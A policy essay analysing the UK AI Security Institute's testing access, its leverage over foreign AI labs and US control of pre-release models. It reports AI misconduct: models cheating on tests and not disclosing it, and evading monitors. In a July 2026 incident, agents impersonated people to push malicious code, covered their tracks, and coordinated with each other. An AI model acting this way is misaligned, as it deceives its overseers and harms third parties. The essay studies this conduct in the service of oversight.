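AI models have quickly solved AISI's ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10, and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Zero Energy was supposed to last longer, but Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that the models "blew through" it the first time, and the speed of progress caught the institute off guard, according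 to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Once every new model solves a cyber range, evaluators can no longer tell from success alone how much more capable the latest one is, although time and cost still give some indication. This is a problem for AISI, whose mission is to minimise surprise. AISI found in May that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every few months, so a replacement range that takes five months to build may be out of date when it is finished.

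Test results can also understate or overstate what a model can do. AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when it allows them more computing power, so an agent may fail only because it had too little. A model can pass by exploiting a fault in the test instead of doing the task. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for such cheating had attempted it, and that the models didn't reliably disclose it when asked.

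Evaluators often catch cheating by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but this method is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what the reasoning contains when told to. When a monitor saw only the models' actions, recent models also evaded it more often than older ones did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these changes came faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

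These problems make AISI's verdicts less certain and easier for a lab to dispute. They affect every evaluator, including the labs' own, so AISI keeps its advantage over less skilled bodies.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI's worst failure happened in July 2026, during its own tests comparing a new cyber range with an older one in 122 runs with seven models. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which it can do as a trusted tester.

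On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code (AISI's *Incident Report* (2026)).

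AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Its review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only an alert human had prevented harm.

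Poor test design is part of the explanation. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. Pinsent Masons, citing the technical report, noted that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. But agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough.

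AISI informed GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its account in August. It said it would work with METR on an independent review, and promised to restrict what agents can reach on the internet, monitor tests as they run, and check that the intended solution works. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test, whereas cyber ranges previously had it by default. On 1 October AISI published an update on these security changes and the work that remained.

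The incident also led to new research. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and in October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The analysis made AISI look less competent than publishing nothing would have, but other evaluators used similar settings and could learn from it. In November OpenAI evidently still trusted AISI enough to let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before release with the cyber safeguards off.

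## Access to unreleased models

AISI could run its November test of GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI agreed to it. Few of the other expert bodies needed such permission. The IETF's engineers could study TCP/IP freely because they had designed it, and the Bank of England can select a bank for a CBEST test without waiting for it to volunteer. But a frontier model runs on computers that the lab controls, so outsiders see only what the lab allows.

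AISI's expertise would also go out of date without access to new models, because its staff learn what to look for by working on the latest ones. AISI lists pre-deployment access among the resources that support its staff, along with its budget and priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing equipment. The government can supply the money and computers itself but not the models, because most frontier labs are American. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to an American company.

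### What each kind of access is good for

The simplest kind of access is the public interface, the app or service open to any customer. A tester with only this access can't easily tell whether a model fails because it can't do a task or because it refuses. Suppose one model could carry out a certain attack half the time but refuses 98% of requests, while another never refuses but succeeds only 1% of the time. Through the public interface, each succeeds about once in 100 requests. With the safeguards off, the first succeeds about 50 times in 100 and the second still only once.

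The first model is far more dangerous, because someone may find a jailbreak, or steal the model and run it without the lab's filters. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October 2026 that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

| Kind of access | What a tester can learn | What the tester still can't see |
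|---|---|---|
| **Public interface** | What ordinary users can get from the model | What it could do without safeguards, and anything about models not yet on sale |
| **Early version** | Flaws that the lab can still repair before release | Changes the lab makes after the test |
| **Version without safeguards** | The most the model can do | How well the safeguards would stop a real user |
| **Internal information**, such as training methods and the lab's own test results | Why the model behaves as it does, and how the lab uses it | Whatever the lab leaves out |

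AISI often combines several of these, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Testing an early version is useful mainly because there is still time to act on the results, though not much. AISI ran its cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days.

Removing the safeguards creates risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 was running without its cyber safeguards when it took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. A lab that gives a tester a model without safeguards has to trust the tester's security as well as its judgement.

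Internal information is the hardest to get, and it matters most when test results could be misleading. For example, the lab may have trained the model on tasks that resemble the test, which evaluators may not be able to tell from the model's answers alone.

### Agreements without penalties

Companies give AISI all of this access voluntarily. In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised Britain early or priority access to their models, and at Bletchley that November a larger group of companies supported government testing before release. The promises weren't legally binding, and the labs were slow to keep them. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had yet to let the institute test a model before release. Anthropic did so within months, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The government signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in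 2025.

A lab that stops sharing its models with AISI pays no fine and keeps its British customers. But it loses the free help of specialists who have found dozens of flaws and know things about national security threats that its own staff don't. It also loses a respected name to cite in its system cards, and may make British ministers keener to legislate. A lab that withdrew on its own would probably look as if it had something to hide, while one whose government had asked it to withdraw could give that as the reason.

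These losses are real but modest, and the American institute (CAISI) or private evaluators could make up for some of them. A lab can lose much more by refusing a request from Washington.

### How Washington gained control

Most frontier labs are based in the United States, so the US government is their home state and has legal authority over them. During 2026 it began to use that position to decide who could have the most capable models. When Anthropic planned to give its hacking-capable Mythos model to about 70 more companies, for a total of around 120 organisations, the White House objected. It was worried about security and whether there was enough computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

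The US government was also expanding its own testing. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June an executive order asked companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Lobbyists had reportedly got this cut from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order would give the US government an exclusive preview before any other "trusted partner", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

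Ten days after the order, the US government went beyond voluntary measures when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly because of concerns that people could get around the models' guardrails. Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. American officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to every country, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The US lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

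The same month, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of partners who could use restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). In August, officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the new framework for reviewing models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime".

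By the end of the summer, a request from the White House carried an implied threat. Anthropic's foreign customers had just lost access to its best models, and the company had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

### September and October 2026

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and offered it only to a set of American organisations. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including international ones, "as quickly as possible". About a week after the launch, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for pre-launch testing, although comparable American organisations had. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing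 body* (2026) reports that it was the first Anthropic model AISI had missed.

The model's limited release made this worse for AISI because Mythos 5.1 had no public interface. Evaluators who miss the early version of an ordinary product can at least use its public interface after launch.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI was still working closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. But some officials feared that reviewing frontier models would become Washington's job alone, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

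On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

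The first reason makes some sense. If a new model is good at finding security flaws, a government will want to fix its own systems before many people have the model. That would justify giving American defenders a head start of days or weeks. It is a weaker reason for denying access to a close ally whose testers help find faults in the model's safeguards, especially when private American organisations already have access.

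On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The next day, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI would continue testing the most powerful models before release. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" of this. But The Next Web's *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reported that he added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

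### When did the White House make the request?

The often-quoted figure of 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The request must have been made before the first report, but the accounts disagree about how long before.

Politico's story appeared two days after the launches of 22 September. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) treats the request as covering those models, so the White House must have made it before 22 September if that is right. Butcher implies an earlier date, writing that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. He also dates the order to September, and both statements can be true only if the White House acted on the day of the launch. One of them is probably slightly wrong.

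The senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which suggests it began even earlier, and the June order had already foreseen that the US government would see new models first. OpenAI could still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra without breaking this policy, because the White House wanted labs to wait for an American review, not to exclude Britain altogether. OpenAI may have completed that review in time.

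The evidence suggests that the White House was already influencing what Anthropic shared by the end of August, several weeks before Politico reported the practice. If the restriction began with Mythos 5.1, about 40 days passed between that model's launch and the report that Washington had lifted the restriction. It probably applied to OpenAI for a much shorter time.

### Why did Washington change course?

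The US government has not publicly explained the reversal. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the Telegraph report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Most of what is known comes from the British side. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan. Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the United States, and he credited a meeting that King Charles held for AI executives and ministers at Dumfries House in Scotland.

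That meeting was on 17 September, according to Scripps News' *The king and AI* (2026), a week before the Politico report, so it can't have been a response to the publicity. It may have given ministers a chance to complain about Mythos 5.1 in person, though. Narayan also had a reason to credit British diplomacy, since he was the minister responsible for it.

The reversal may have had little to do with Britain. The administration was becoming less hostile to safety measures in general. On 9 October its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters interpreted the reversal as a softer stance on international AI safety efforts. The Americans may also have finished reviewing the models, which would have removed the reason for waiting.

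### Permission or value?

One reading of the episode is that the developer's home state holds the decisive power. Washington asked, Anthropic apparently complied, and AISI's skill didn't prevent it. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, expected more such episodes. He argued that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In his view, Americans might see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access as an attempt to govern their technology from abroad.

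Washington may instead have restored AISI's access because it valued the testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, so excluding AISI would make American models less thoroughly tested. Britain's earlier failure also supports this explanation. In June it asked unsuccessfully for its people to be able to use American models, but in October it succeeded when it asked to test them, which is also useful to the labs and the US government.

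Both readings can be true. The first is about who decides, and the reversal doesn't count against it, because Washington made that decision too. The second is about what influenced the decision, and the public evidence for it is thin. Several facts would help:

- **Which other countries regained access.** If the American change applied equally to every friendly government, a general softening would explain it better than AISI's skill. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but had not received Mythos 5.1.
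- **How close allies with smaller testing teams fared.** Canada and Australia share intelligence with the United States as Britain does. If AISI got access and they didn't, its expertise would be a more likely reason than the alliance.
- **What American officials and the labs said in private.** Records of CAISI or OpenAI asking for AISI's tests to resume would be direct evidence that they valued them.
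- **What Britain offered in return.** If ministers made a concession on trade or online regulation, Britain paid for the access with something other than expertise.
- **What happens at the next disagreement.** AISI's access is more secure if it survives a finding that embarrasses an American lab or a model that worries the White House more than Mythos 5.1 did.

AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November shows that the access was real for at least one lab. A similar test of an unreleased Anthropic model would be better evidence, because Anthropic was the first company to hold one back. But neither test would show why Washington agreed.

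For now, the evidence that the home state decides is much stronger than the evidence that AISI's expertise changed that state's decision. I still give some weight to the role of expertise, mainly because of the difference between June and October.

### Evaluators inside the labs

While governments argued over access to early versions of models, two labs gave private evaluators more internal information than outsiders usually get. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the resident examiners whom American bank supervisors place inside large banks. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies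 what happens inside models).

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| **Right to publish** | Yes, and Anthropic can't veto a report | Yes, independently |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| **Delay** | No right to delay announced | OpenAI can request a delay |

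The right to publish matters most for an evaluator's influence. If METR finds a serious problem at Anthropic, customers, insurers and governments can learn about it even if the company would rather they didn't. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so the METR arrangement is an exception even at Anthropic.

OpenAI's terms leave more room for disagreement. Much of what an assessor learns inside a lab is confidential in some sense, so the protection depends on how narrowly OpenAI interprets "confidential". A delay can also matter as much as a redaction, because a warning published a month after a launch may still be useful but comes too late to support postponing the launch. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor who wants to be invited back may find it hard to refuse.

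The comparison with bank examiners also has limits. An examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. METR can't punish Anthropic, and its access depends on Anthropic's agreement.

The home state can also block embedded evaluators' access. Apollo Research is based in London, so a future White House request to keep models from foreign testers could exclude it, regardless of what OpenAI has promised about publication.

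## Does evaluation expertise give leverage over foreign AI labs?

Suppose Washington stays out of the way and the labs keep sharing their models with the AI Security Institute (AISI). British testers would then have the access they need, but not necessarily leverage, which is the ability to make a party do something costly that it would not otherwise do. The argument that their skill also brings leverage has five premises:

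1. The evaluator knows something about the model that the lab and others don't.
2. It will go on knowing more than they do.
3. The lab values the evaluator's verdict.
4. The evaluator can publish that verdict or withhold it.
5. The lab will therefore accept conditions it dislikes.

The last of these is really the conclusion, and it also requires assuming that refusing would hurt the lab more than accepting the condition.

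### Knowing something the lab doesn't

AISI has found dozens of flaws that labs had missed. Part of the reason may be that a government evaluator can draw on secret information, such as which attacks a hostile state has tried and why they failed. A lab can't easily get that information, though it can hire experts such as virologists. When AISI took its present name in 2025, the government said the institute would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* describes a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI works with the national security community, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

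Secrecy also limits how the testers can use such knowledge. If they tell a lab that an answer about a toxin is dangerous but can't explain why, the lab and everyone else have to take their word for it. American agencies have their own secrets and are better placed to share them with American companies.

But a lab can block an answer without knowing exactly why it is dangerous, and British and American secrets are unlikely to overlap completely. The best-supported part of the argument is that AISI can also learn things about a model without any secrets. After the July 2026 incident, Anthropic called its own model's treatment of a software maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI discovered this behaviour by accident, in a test whose design had partly enabled it, so the episode is weak evidence of its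 skill. But Anthropic still learned something important about Mythos 5 from the test.

### Staying ahead

AISI can compare models from rival companies before release. No lab can do this, however many experts it hires, because no lab lets a competitor's staff test its unreleased models. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so what AISI learns from one test can guide the next.

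However, a lab that wants AISI's method for finding jailbreaks can offer a job to whoever devised it, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI pays less than the private sector. The labs' budgets are also growing much faster than AISI's. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times what it was a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). At that rate, its revenue in one day is about equal to AISI's budget for all of 2025.

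Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government. Staff who leave for a lab keep their skills but lose access to other companies' models and to new intelligence. Labs that hire AISI's staff therefore threaten its lead in methods more than its lead in comparing models.

A harder problem is that models may notice when someone is testing them. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because they were better trained or because they recognised the evaluation. Anthropic can investigate this by looking inside the model and comparing versions from different stages of training. An outsider who sees only the model's behaviour has much less evidence.

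If this problem gets worse, the advantage will shift towards the labs and the private evaluators working inside them. AISI would still be useful as a sceptic, since a lab has an interest in believing that its training worked. But labs could ignore AISI's doubts more easily if it couldn't show whether the training had worked.

### Why a lab would care

A lab wants to learn about flaws in its models before its customers do. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that many of the largest customers have no long-term contract and could leave. Anthropic also warned investors that liabilities from a catastrophe could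 exceed its insurance, according to Sacra.

AISI isn't the only body that can find the flaws, and some of its rivals are in the labs' home country. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August. A lab that has satisfied American testers has less need for British ones, and it may not be allowed to use them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the US government had not published the framework by mid-October, so it was unclear whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

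Still, a second team usually finds something the first one missed. A British evaluation might also appeal to customers who don't want to rely on Washington's. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. A bank in Tokyo might well find that attractive, but AISI would gain leverage only if the bank asked for its opinion before signing a contract, which nothing obliges the bank to do.

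### Publishing and withholding

An evaluator that can't punish labs most plausibly gets its leverage from their fear of bad publicity. Anthropic in particular sells itself partly on trust, and an official report that one of its models had deceived its testers would hurt it more than the same criticism from a competitor.

The findings most damaging to a lab are the hardest to publish. If AISI finds a way to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a model, publishing the method would help attackers. A responsible evaluator waits until the lab has fixed the flaw, and by then the news is that the lab acted on a warning.

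Findings about capability can even help a lab's sales. AISI warned defenders when it reported that OpenAI's latest model had solved the institute's hardest hacking test in every run, but it also told customers how capable the model was.

AISI could also lose access to a lab's next model if it published against the lab's wishes or refused to test. AISI was founded to minimise surprise, and refusing to test would make surprises more likely. The lab could meanwhile take its model to another evaluator.

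AISI can disclose that a flaw exists, and how long the lab took to fix it, without describing how to exploit it. A lab that shut AISI out after a critical report would draw attention to the report. Criticism also doesn't have to end a relationship: Anthropic published Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. But an evaluator that depends on a lab's consent will probably hesitate to publish anything the lab would strongly object to, and the lab knows this.

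### The lab's decision in numbers

Suppose a lab has revenue of $50 billion a year and a margin of 50%, so it keeps $25 billion after paying to serve its customers. That revenue is realistic, since Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and would reach $50 billion for the year if its fourth quarter matched its third. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

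The other figures are illustrative. Sacra points out that Anthropic's published costs don't establish its gross margin, because its computing bill covers more than serving customers. If the UK supplies 4% of the lab's sales and the EU 20%, the margin at stake is $1 billion in the UK and $5 billion in the EU. If Anthropic's figure of a third of sales outside the United States is typical, 20% for the EU is probably too high, since it leaves only about 9% for countries outside the US, UK and EU.

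A government now imposes one of two conditions on a lab. The cheaper one costs the lab $0.1 billion a year, perhaps for extra staff and computing time to support outside tests. The other costs $1.5 billion, perhaps because it delays several launches. The government threatens to exclude the lab from its market for a year if the lab refuses. The lab compares the cost of the condition with its expected loss from refusing, which is the margin at stake multiplied by the chance that the government carries out the threat.

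| Who threatens | Chance of exclusion | Expected loss | Condition costing $0.1bn | Condition costing $1.5bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | Certain | $1bn | Accepts | Refuses |
| **EU** | Certain | $5bn | Accepts | Accepts |
| **UK** | One in four | $0.25bn | Accepts | Refuses |
| **EU** | One in four | $1.25bn | Accepts | Refuses |

Even if the lab is certain it would be excluded for refusing, the UK secures only the cheap condition, while the EU secures both. If the lab thinks the chance of exclusion is one in four, the EU loses the expensive condition, because the lab's expected loss of $1.25 billion is less than the $1.5 billion cost of complying. The EU secures that condition only if the lab puts the chance above 30%.

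A lab has good reason to doubt a government's threat to exclude it, because exclusion would also deprive the country's own companies of the lab's models. In June 2026 British ministers spent a weekend asking Washington not to cut off Anthropic's best models. A lab that saw this would find it hard to believe that they would impose the same loss on Britain. If the lab thought the chance of exclusion was below one in ten, Britain could not secure even the condition that would burden the lab little.

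The margin at stake also depends on whether the lab has computers to spare. Anthropic told investors that demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute", Almazora reports. A lab short of compute could sell other customers most of the capacity its British customers had used. If those sales replaced 80% of the lost margin, exclusion from Britain would cost the lab only $0.2 billion. A one-in-four chance of exclusion would then have an expected cost of $0.05 billion, which is less than the cheap condition costs.

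If demand for AI were weak, Britain would have more leverage over foreign labs. According to Almazora, Anthropic had to pay about 80% of the $518 billion it had committed to computing, however much it used. A lab with idle computers would save little by losing its British customers, so its net loss could be nearly all of their $2 billion in revenue. A threat that the UK was certain to carry out would then secure both conditions.

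A lab's home government can do far more damage. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. If the lab in the example lost all its customers for 18 days, it would lose about $1.2 billion in margin, more than it would lose from a year without its British customers. Anthropic lost only part of its business because it could still sell its other models, but it now has no reason to doubt that the US government would carry out a threat.

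The calculation so far has involved no expertise, so a country with 4% of the lab's sales and no testers could make the same threat as Britain. AISI couldn't carry out the threat anyway, because it has no power to exclude anyone.

### What the testers' skill adds

Expertise enters the calculation through the flaws that the evaluator finds. If the evaluator would stop testing for a lab that refused its conditions, the lab accepts when:

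cost of the condition < chance of exclusion × margin lost + value of the flaws that only this evaluator would find

Suppose the flaws would otherwise cost the lab $0.3 billion a year in lawsuits, withdrawn products and lost customers. If nobody else would find them, the evaluator can secure the cheap condition through expertise alone, without any threat of exclusion.

Expertise can also change a lab's decision when a large market's leverage is almost enough. With a one-in-four chance of exclusion from the EU, the lab's expected loss was $1.25 billion, just short of what would make it accept the expensive condition. If the EU also had a team as good as this one, the total would be $1.55 billion and the lab would accept. For the UK, the total is $0.55 billion, which is far too little.

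Now suppose American evaluators would find 80% of the same flaws. The British team's contribution falls to $0.06 billion, too little to secure even the cheap condition by itself. The EU's total falls to $1.31 billion, so it again cannot secure the expensive one. An evaluator's leverage depends on how much better it is than the next one the lab could use. AISI's best option is therefore to specialise in whatever other evaluators do badly.

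The threat to stop testing also has a weakness, because AISI would have to give up the access that keeps its own knowledge current to punish a lab for refusing a fairly small condition. A lab could reasonably guess that AISI would test its next model anyway. It would then have no reason to accept the condition, since AISI would tell it about the flaws regardless.

### Why labs repair flaws but may refuse delays

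AISI has mostly documented repairs. As in the fishing example, the key factor is how much of the harm would fall on the party that decides. For illustration, AISI might warn a lab about two problems, one that the lab can solve by repairing a filter and another that it can solve only by launching a model a month late.

| | Repairing a filter | Launching a month late |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost to the lab** | $0.01bn | $0.5bn |
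| **Expected harm prevented** | $0.4bn | $4bn |
| **Share of harm the lab would bear** | Half | A twentieth |
| **Harm to the lab itself** | $0.2bn | $0.2bn |
| **What a profit-seeking lab does** | Repairs it | Launches on time |

Each warning concerns $0.2 billion of harm to the lab. The lab repairs the filter without any pressure because the repair costs a twentieth of that. The delay would prevent eight times as much harm as it costs, but the lab refuses it because others, such as companies that criminals attack with the model, would bear nearly all of that harm.

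Better evidence may not change the lab's decision. If AISI convinced the lab that the expected harm was $8 billion rather than $4 billion, the lab's own share would rise to $0.4 billion and it would still launch on time. It would delay only if the expected harm exceeded $10 billion.

Delays are expensive for real labs as well. By November, Anthropic's commitments for equipment and computing had grown to about $895 billion, according to Sacra, with $69.8 billion due in the year after September, or about $1.3 billion a week. A week's delay costs less than that, since older models keep earning money. But many of Anthropic's largest customers are free to switch to a competitor's new model in the meantime.

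An evaluator could change the decision by increasing the share of the harm that falls on the lab. If AISI publishes its warning before the launch and the harm then happens, the lab can't claim it wasn't warned, and it may face more lawsuits and lose more customers. If that raises its share from 5% to 15%, the harm to the lab is $0.6 billion and the delay is worth $0.5 billion. This may be the most promising route for an evaluator with no legal powers, but it depends on the evaluator being free to publish before the launch and on courts or customers holding the lab responsible afterwards. It is also limited because a company can't pay out more than it has.

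Labs also care about things other than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects. In April the company voluntarily withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its models, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. A federal judge blocked the blacklisting in August, Almazora reports.

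A lab like this might accept a delay that, according to the table, it would refuse. It might also refuse a condition that would be profitable to accept, so its principles don't reliably help the evaluator. When they do help, the evaluator is giving advice the lab already welcomes. Such advice can matter a great deal to the people it protects, but it is least effective with the labs that care least.

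### How AI evaluation differs from earlier cases

The earlier cases involved different bargains. In this table, "access" means access to whatever the experts need to examine.

| | Type of rule | Who bears the cost | Who controls access | Who relies on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internet standards** | Mostly coordination | Networks and software makers that adopt them | Nobody, since the specifications are public | Nobody needs one, because users can see whether the software works |
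| **Bank capital** | Costly | Banks and their shareholders | National supervisors | Lenders and foreign supervisors |
| **Sandboxes** | Optional, with relaxed requirements | The regulator and the applicants | Companies apply and the regulator chooses | Investors |
| **CBEST** | Costly | The bank under attack | The regulator, which selects most of the banks | The bank and its supervisors |
| **Medicines assessment** | Costly | Drug companies | Companies, but they need approval to sell | Other regulators and buyers |
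| **AI evaluation** | Cheap when it leads to repairs, costly when it leads to delays | Labs | Labs, unless their home state intervenes | Mainly the lab itself |

Internet standards are the best example of influence through expertise, but they are a poor guide to AI evaluation. Networks gained from adopting TCP/IP because it let them reach all the others that used it, while a lab that delays a dangerous model gets no such benefit and may lose customers to labs that don't delay.

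Bank capital rules are closer to AI evaluation in what they demand, because a bank that holds more capital also loses business to rivals that hold less. Supervisors got reluctant banks to comply because they could examine the banks' books and had authority over the largest financial centres. AISI is in a weaker position than even the African tax officials, who could delay an agreement by withholding consent, because a lab can launch its model without AISI's consent.

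Drug companies choose where to apply, much as labs choose their evaluators, but they can't sell a drug in Switzerland without Swissmedic's approval. Governments without strong testing teams could rely on AISI's findings the way other countries rely on Swissmedic's. But they would need findings they could act on, and AISI doesn't certify any model as safe.

Regulatory sandboxes show that a voluntary scheme needs to offer something firms can fail to get. The Financial Conduct Authority can't force a start-up to apply to its sandbox, but it turns most applicants away, so acceptance gives investors some evidence of quality. AISI offers nothing like this. When a system card mentions AISI, customers learn only that it tested the model, and it would test a bad model as willingly as a good one.

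CBEST is the closest match in technique, but its regulator can select a bank that would rather not take part and then supervise the repairs. If banks could decline the test and ignore the results, the testers would be just as skilled, and banks would probably still fix the problems that were cheap to fix.

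## Backing expertise with law, purchasing and allies

CBEST's testers can insist on a test because a regulator with legal authority backs them. AISI has no comparable backing. Parliament could give it some authority, or AISI could work through others who already have influence over the labs, such as the EU, large customers, insurers and allied governments.

### The bill that Starmer's government never introduced

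Before the 2024 election, a Commons committee worried about reports that AISI couldn't get access to some models, and told the next government to be ready to legislate, according to Computer Weekly. Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and Keir Starmer's government repeated the plan that July. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, later said the law would make the labs' voluntary testing promises binding. Ministers delayed the bill in 2025, reportedly to align with the Trump administration, and still had not introduced it when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026.

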